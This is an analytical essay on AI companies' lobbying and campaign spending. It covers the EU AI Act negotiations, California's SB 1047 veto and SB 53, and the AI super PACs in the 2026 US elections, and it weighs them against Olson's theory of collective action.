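Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, said of OpenAI, "They got what they asked for." The documents can't show that OpenAI's lobbying caused that outcome. Microsoft and Google had also argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that apply AI to high-risk tasks. In October 2022 the US government warned that risk-management duties for all general-purpose AI providers would be "very burdensome", according to Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022). Officials could also have reached the same view on their own, since the Act was originally designed to regulate uses of AI.

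OpenAI sent the white paper to the Commission and the Council, but Perrigo found the changes in Parliament's text. The Council's position from late 2022 still applied some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, according to *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels. OpenAI had seven meetings with members of Parliament in 2023, but freedom of information requests don't cover those members' records, so we know little about what it told them.

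The "final" text in Perrigo's article was Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023, not the law. It also contained new duties for foundation models that OpenAI hadn't requested, such as assessing foreseeable risks to safety and democracy and publishing a summary of copyrighted training data. OpenAI was not yet satisfied with the Act that May, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave Europe if it couldn't comply. He soon withdrew the warning.

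### The French, German and Italian paper

By late October 2023 the negotiators seemed close to a two-tier deal that would place some duties on all foundation models and more on the most powerful. The largest companies disagreed about the tiers. Microsoft wrote to governments on 13 October that the Act should focus only on the most capable models, while Google urged negotiators to reject the top tier. Microsoft sent its letter four days before the first public reports of the tiered plan, and Corporate Europe Observatory takes this timing as evidence that the company had inside information.

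On 9 November, France, Germany and Italy came out against any rules for foundation models at a Council working group. Parliament's representatives ended the meeting two hours early, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. Nine days later, the three governments circulated a short paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI, and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models. Developers would have to publish "model cards" describing each model's capabilities, limits and testing. There would be no sanctions at first. Governments could add them if developers kept breaking the codes, but only after an impact assessment.

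Two start-ups had been asking for much the same thing. France's Mistral, founded that spring, and Germany's Aleph Alpha both wanted the Act to regulate applications and leave the models alone. Cédric O, Mistral's adviser and co-founder, had called for more regulation of AI when he was President Macron's digital minister, a post he held until 2022. In June 2023 he helped organise an open letter in which more than 150 executives objected to Parliament's text, and in October he warned that the Act could "kill" Mistral, according to TIME's *E.U.’s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members*.

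Aleph Alpha's access was just as good. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) counted 12 meetings between the company and German ministers or state secretaries from June to November 2023, including at least one with Chancellor Olaf Scholz. The company's founder, Jonas Andrulis, also attended a cabinet retreat.

The governments said openly that they wanted to help companies like these. Germany's economy minister, Robert Habeck, worried that very large companies could comply with the Act while smaller ones such as Aleph Alpha struggled. France's finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, said that "before regulating, we must innovate", and cited Mistral. France had announced €500 million to support AI "champions", and Germany was raising its funding for AI research to nearly €1 billion over two years. Ministers also had their own reasons to seek out AI companies. An internal German memo from April 2023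 recommended making the economy ministry "visible" in the field because the media were covering AI so heavily.

France's position had changed since it chaired the Council in 2022, when its draft extended the Act to general-purpose AI. Mistral didn't exist then, and its founding may have given France more to lose from such rules. ChatGPT's release in between may also have affected France's position. The country chairing the Council is supposed to broker a compromise, so the 2022 draft may not have been what France wanted.

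Parliament was hostile to the paper, which one official called "a declaration of war", according to Euractiv (2023). Axel Voss, a German conservative who had earlier opposed classing systems like ChatGPT as high-risk, said Parliament could not accept it. AI researchers warned the German government that dropping foundation models would be a "historic failure", and Amnesty International also objected.

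The proposal also threatened smaller firms that build on other companies' models. Jascha Bareis argued in *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that it would move compliance and liability costs from the biggest developers to thousands of small businesses and public agencies. But the chairman of Airbus had helped organise O's letter, so some companies outside the AI industry sided with the developers. *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (Meyer, 2023) reported that Europe's creative industries took the opposite side because they wanted developers to disclose their training data.

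Negotiators reached a deal in December after 36 hours of talks.

| | The three governments' paper | The final Act |
|---|---|---|
| **Legal force** | Codes of conduct | Binding duties |
| **All models** | Model cards | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data, with some exceptions for open models |
| **Most powerful models** | No separate tier | Extra duties to test for and reduce "systemic risks" and to report serious incidents |
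| **Penalties** | None at first | Fines |

The three governments lost on most of these points, but the start-ups were content. Mistral's chief executive called the final Act "perfectly manageable for us", and Andrulis said it was "fine". One reason is the threshold that negotiators set for the upper tier, which by default covers models whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote in March 2024 that only GPT-4 exceeded it, so the heaviest duties would fall first on an American competitor.

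Corporate Europe Observatory nevertheless called the deal a "major victory" for Big Tech, because it removed most of the duties Parliament had proposed, such as checks on fundamental rights. That is true compared with Parliament's position of June 2023, but the deal left developers worse off than the Commission's 2021 proposal, which had no rules for these models.

### How well Olson's theory fits

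The developers' stakes were as concentrated as Olson's theory requires. One estimate put about ten companies in the proposed top tier, and they could afford detailed work that few campaign groups could match. Meta sent governments a 134-page table with its own wording for dozens of articles, laid out like the document the negotiators were using. When Corporate Europe Observatory counted senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023, 84 of 97 were with companies and trade associations and only 12 were with civil society. (The group later gave a corporate share of 78 percent for the year.)

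Access didn't guarantee agreement, however. Industry also accounted for two-thirds of the AI meetings that members of Parliament had recorded by October 2023, yet Parliament took the toughest position of the three institutions. This fits the finding by Dür and colleagues that business does better in EU legislation when Parliament has a smaller role.

The journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that lobbying by Microsoft, Google and other large companies tailed off towards the end of the negotiations because Mistral was doing their "dirty work". If so, the large firms were free riding on a small one, whereas Olson expected small members of a group to leave the work to large ones. His condition can still accommodate this, since even a small share of the gain is worth pursuing if lobbying costs very little, and Mistral already had a former minister on its side. In February 2024 Microsoft announced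 a €15 million investment in Mistral, and Green members of Parliament asked whether the start-up had been a front for Microsoft, though the investment alone doesn't show that it was.

Olson's theory explains why Mistral and Aleph Alpha lobbied, but not why governments listened. Mistral had 22 employees and could hardly have outspent Google. The start-ups' advantage was that France and Germany each wanted a national AI champion. In Callander's terms, they had a sympathetic message for governments with a direct say in the Council. American companies could not have made the same case, despite their far larger budgets.

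### Lobbying since the Act became law

The digital industry's declared spending on EU lobbying rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*. The ten biggest spenders accounted for €49 million of the 2025 total, or about a third (Euronews, 2025). Both articles use figures that Corporate Europe Observatory and its German counterpart, LobbyControl, compiled from the EU's transparency register. The totals cover lobbying on all subjects, though the two groups found that AI was the most lobbied topic in the first half of 2025.

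By May 2026, Meta was declaring spending of at least €10 million a year on EU lobbying, Amazon €9 million, Apple €8 million and Microsoft €7 million, according to LobbyControl's *The EU’s 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026). The report's €73 million total for the tech sector includes only the 23 companies and associations that declared €1 million or more, so it doesn't show a fall from the earlier €151 million.

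The register is voluntary and contains many errors. A 2025 complaint by LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory led to €47.7 million of corrections across all industries. Only €2.45 million of that was spending lobbyists had left out, and the rest came from reducing or deleting inflated entries, although LobbyControl stresses that companies under-report. Non-commercial groups declare their whole budgets instead of their lobbying budgets, so we can't use the register to measure how much more the industry spends than its opponents.

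After the Act passed, much of the lobbying moved to the code of practice, a voluntary document on how developers of general-purpose models can meet their legal duties. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, Meta complained of "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper on the second draft. Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, reported that the US government also sent the Commission a letter opposing the code. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the companies had succeeded in weakening the code. But when the Commission published the final version in July 2025, Meta, the industry's biggest spender on lobbying, still refused to sign.

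The Commission proposed changes to the Act itself that November, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. It had held five workshops to hear about problems with existing rules. Of the 138 attendees, 114 were companies and nine were civil society organisations. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl (2026) compared the package with the tech companies' demands and found many matches. As with OpenAI's white paper, the matches don't prove that lobbying caused the changes. The Commission had its own reasons to act, since Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness had already named the AI Act as a target for deregulation.

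Parliament adopted the AI part of the package in June 2026. It delays the rules for most high-risk uses by 16 months, to December 2027, and for some until August 2028. The duties on risk management, data and human oversight stay the same, according to Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026). The package also simplifies the rules for smaller organisations and restricts sexual deepfakes further, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. Campaigners had called the original package, which also covered privacy law, the biggest rollback of digital rights in EU history. Raposo, who thinks the Act regulates too much, dismissed the changes to it as "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026).

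The delay doesn't cover the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce those in August 2026, as planned, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026). So the extra time went to the many companies and public bodies that build or use high-risk systems. The few companies that develop the largest models got extra time only for any high-risk systems they also build or use. Olson would have expected the small group to do better. This may be partly because European business as a whole is already organised. BusinessEurope, its main association, declares spending at least €6 million a year on lobbying and has published a list of almost 140 rules it wants cut or changed. Competitiveness had also become one of the Commission's own goals, much as supporting national champions had been for France and Germany in 2023.

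## California's SB 1047 and the 2026 elections: votes, a veto and campaign money

EU negotiators settled the AI Act in private, but American legislators made several of their main decisions on AI by recorded vote. In 2026, AI companies and their investors also spent heavily on elections. If Olson's argument is right, industry's advantage should be smallest in public contests like these.

### What SB 1047 would have required

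Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered AI models that cost at least $100 million and took 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train, ten times the EU's threshold for its upper tier, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. It also covered versions that another company had spent at least $10 million modifying. The bill applied to any developer that did business in California, even if it was based elsewhere.

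SB 1047 would have required developers to publish and follow safety protocols and to be able to shut down any model they controlled. They would also have needed an annual outside audit and had to take "reasonable care" to avoid catastrophes such as biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure (Kohler and Klaus, *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, 2024). The state attorney general could have held them liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

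Supporters said that most large developers had already promised to do much of this, in commitments the White House brokered in 2023 and in others made at the Seoul summit in 2024. Opponents thought that the feared catastrophes were fantasies and that the bill would hurt American competitiveness and intrude on the federal government's responsibility for national security.

The two sides also disagreed about open models, which anyone can download and modify. Opponents pointed out that a developer can't switch off other people's copies and may not be able to foresee how they will be used. Supporters replied that amendments had largely dealt with this by August. The shutdown duty, for instance, applied only to models within the developer's control. Legislators also dropped the first version's perjury penalties and adopted the "reasonable care" standard. Kohler and Klaus point out that American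 courts already expect companies to take reasonable care that their products don't hurt people, so the duty was less new than it sounded.

### Who took sides

In California, outside organisations can "sponsor" a bill by helping to write and promote it. SB 1047 had three sponsors, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten, whose account relies on anonymous supporters of the bill. The first, the Center for AI Safety, is a research and advocacy group that probably supplied technical expertise. It has received grants from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The second, Encode Justice, is a youth movement. The third, Economic Security Project Action, is a progressive nonprofit that wanted the state to build a computing cluster for academics, and the bill included one.

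Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops large models, also backed the bill, as did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. The union's letter to the governor was mostly about AI copying its members' voices and taking their jobs. Its support fits Olson's by-product theory well, because actors had organised long before to negotiate contracts, so their union could support an AI bill without recruiting anyone.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, AI trade groups and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House. Anthropic criticised an early version and asked for changes. After legislators adopted some of them, Anthropic told the governor that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, but that it wasn't certain of this.

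Some opponents called the bill an attempt at regulatory capture by the largest AI companies. Three of those companies fought it, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. Anthropic or xAI may still have expected the bill to hurt their rivals more than themselves.

Both sides also claimed public support. Opponents released a poll whose wording supporters considered biased. People from both camps then worked out a fairer question, and Californians favoured the bill by 62 percent to 25, according to Astral Codex Ten. Many respondents had probably never heard of SB 1047, so their answers depended on how the question described it. A 37-point lead on wording that opponents helped choose is still good evidence of which way people leaned. It doesn't show how many cared enough to call the governor or change their vote, and politicians have more reason to worry about those people.

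### Two legislative majorities and one veto

Like the safety bill in the worked example, SB 1047 had diffuse benefits and concentrated costs. But it also had patrons to pay for advocacy and, in Wiener, a political entrepreneur of the kind Wilson described. Wiener became interested in AI partly by attending "AI salons", where researchers, activists and entrepreneurs discussed the technology's future.

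The Senate first passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The Assembly approved an amended version by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to it by 30 to 9 the next day, according to the encyclopaedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The Senate's "no" votes rose from one to nine even though the amendments had softened the bill. Most of the added "no" votes could have come from the seven of 40 senators who hadn't voted in May, since "yes" votes fell by only two.

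Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Opponents would have had to remove eight "yes" votes to stop it in the Assembly, but after it passed they needed to persuade only the governor. An override requires two-thirds of each chamber. The Assembly's 48 votes were six short, and California's legislature hadn't overridden a governor for more than four decades. In Olson's condition, the veto power lowers C, the cost of obtaining the collective good, for anyone the governor listens to.

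Newsom gave two main reasons for vetoing the bill. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he wrote that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" when smaller ones might prove as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions", regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting (quoted in The Decoder's *Newsom rejects California's AI bill, says it gives false sense of security*).

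Astral Codex Ten dismisses these reasons and points to Newsom's donors. Ron Conway, a technology investor, helped rally the industry behind Newsom against the 2021 recall and gave $200,000 to the campaign opposing it. Conway apparently lobbied against SB 1047, and two other politically connected investors, Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan, also opposed the bill. The blog adds that Newsom signed several less important AI bills, including one on deepfakes, to hide his motive. But a governor who sincerely preferred to regulate particular uses of AI would have signed those bills too.

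Newsom's later conduct is a better test. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Models covered** | At least $100 million and 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train | More than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, with the fullest duties for developers that have revenue above $500 million |
| **Safety plans** | Publish and follow them | Publish and follow them |
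| **Duty of care** | "Reasonable care" to avoid catastrophes | None |
| **Shutdown capability** | Required | Not required |
| **Outside audits** | Every year | Not required |

SB 53 also singles out the largest models and doesn't depend on how people use them, so it is open to both of the objections in the veto message. What changed was the burden on developers. That suggests Newsom's real objection was to the cost of SB 1047, which was also the industry's objection. He could have reached that view without any lobbying, since many of the leading AI companies are based in his state. He had also appointed expert advisers after the veto, and they may have persuaded him that a lighter law was worthwhile. (One of them, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had written against SB 1047 and founded a start-up that Andreessen Horowitz backed.)

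Newsom's staff memos and the dates of his conversations with donors would help show whether lobbying caused his veto of SB 1047. If his office had recommended a veto before the donors called, lobbying would look less important. It would also help to compare SB 1047 with other bills, especially ones that raised the same policy problems but that his donors didn't mind. California's lobbying filings list the bills a company lobbied on, but not what it told the governor. On present evidence, lobbying is a plausible cause of the veto, but nobody has shown that it was decisive.

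### From state laws to a federal fight

New York followed with the RAISE Act, which requires developers of the largest models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. Two large states had then passed laws on catastrophic AI risks, though both laws were weaker than SB 1047.

On 1 July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposed moratorium on state AI laws from that year's budget bill. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because even Ted Cruz, its main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove the moratorium after a compromise collapsed. The moratorium's opponents were also well organised, and included Republican governors and a bipartisan group of state attorneys general, who had their own powers to protect. That December, President Trump signed an executive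 order to challenge state AI laws in court, backed by a threat to withhold some federal broadband money.

### Who paid for the 2026 campaigns

Super PACs must name their donors, and the AI ones focus on a single industry, so their records show more clearly than lobbying reports who is paying. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs launched in August 2025 with about $100 million, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million (Gage, 2026, *The AI Factions*). Each gift was nearly as large as Meta's federal lobbying budget for 2025.

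A national law that overrode state rules would be a collective good for AI developers. A few donors with very large stakes paid for much of the campaign to get one, which is close to what Olson predicted.

The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Gage reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit arm. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic said the money could not be used on elections, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own to the network. The restriction may matter less than it seems, because a gift that covers a group's other work can free up money from other donors for campaigns.

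Press reports often combined AI money with cryptocurrency money. The $250 million total in White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, includes $170 million from crypto, which leaves about $80 million for AI. Gage counts $72.3 million from AI-focused super PACs by 6 November, of which $27.9 million came from the industry's side and $44.4 million from groups that want more regulation. The supposedly disorganised side spent about 60 percent more. (These figures cover direct spending on races. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies and donors on both sides had given over $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits.)

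Public First depends on patrons rather than an organised public, and the largest patron Gage names is Anthropic, an AI company that the rules would bind. Anthropic's support doesn't fit easily with a simple version of Olson's theory, which treats AI companies as a group with one interest. The company may believe its own warnings about AI and be acting as a patron for everyone else. It may also expect safety rules to cost its rivals more, or think that a reputation for caution attracts customers and staff. These motives can coexist, and donations alone don't show which ones apply. Support for a rule that cost Anthropic more than its competitors would be better evidence that it believes its warnings.

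Guardrails Alliance, a second pro-regulation group, looks more like a popular movement. It draws on AI-industry employees, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors. But the teachers, like the actors in California, had already organised for other reasons.

### The Bores primary

The most expensive race was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, in which Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, was a candidate. Sledge reports that the two networks spent $21.3 million for and against him, or 42 percent of the $50.7 million they spent on the primaries. Stan reports a slightly higher total, with Public First spending about $15 million for Bores and Leading the Future spending more than $8.1 million against him.

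Bores finished second, so the side with less money won. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the millions Leading the Future spent did not replace a supporter of regulation with an opponent. The spending may still have helped the group if other legislators concluded that writing an AI law would bring them well-funded opposition, but election results can't measure that effect.

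The rewards for political entrepreneurs were mixed. Bores lost his primary, while Wiener won a US House seat that November with Public First's support.

### The general election

In the general election, Leading the Future lost all three competitive races it entered, by Gage's count. It spent the most on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. The total was $4.8 million according to press reports, or $3.2 million according to federal records. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". In October, before the vote, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

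The election was also a landslide for the Democrats. The morning after, Hashim wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that they might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats. The candidates Gage names give a rough idea of how much the landslide mattered.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| **Backed by Public First** | 4 won, 0 lost | 1 won, 4 lost |
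| **Backed by Leading the Future, outside safe seats** | 1 won, 0 lost | 0 won, 3 lost |

All five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost, whichever network backed them. In Florida's 25th District, the Democrat backed by Leading the Future beat the Republican backed by Public First. The sample is tiny, but nothing in it suggests that a candidate's backers in the AI industry mattered more than the candidate's party.

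The same caution applies to the best record on the pro-regulation side. Guardrails Alliance and another group, Tomorrow Together, opposed ten candidates between them, and all ten lost. The total is 11 if Jon Husted of Ohio, whom both groups opposed, is counted twice. Nine of the ten were Republicans.

Safe seats, by contrast, inflate win rates. Fairshake, the main crypto network, advertised 86 wins in 93 races. White found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also put most of its general-election money into safe seats, where a donation can earn a future legislator's goodwill but rarely changes the result. By Sledge's count, only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races as of late October.

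The November elections were only a small test of the AI industry's money. White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) reports that crypto and AI super PACs backed the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races to be decided, and spent $74.7 million on those nine. Crypto's campaign in Ohio accounted for $64 million of that. AI money in the nine defeats was only about $7 million, including nearly $1 million from Public First.

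Many of the networks' advertisements were also not about AI. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (2026), Koltai found that one for a Utah Democrat praised him for having fought "back against MAGA", while one for a Texas Republican called him a "MAGA warrior". A victory for either candidate would have been weak evidence that voters accepted the industry's case. The choice of message suggests that the industry's strategists doubted they could win by campaigning on AI.

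### Data centres

Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, many of which imposed bans or moratoriums. Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026).

These results are weak evidence that a latent group has organised. The people who live near a planned data centre are few, and each may face noise, building work and higher electricity bills. They can easily find each other and act through a local vote, so Olson would expect them to organise. No small local group has a similar stake in rules against catastrophic risks from AI models, so opposition to data centres may not turn into pressure for such rules.

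In one poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, the question combined the two subjects, and more people named other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, attributes Democratic victories partly to anger about data centres. Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside certain local races and ballot measures, but expects members of Congress to fear the industry's super PACs less than before.
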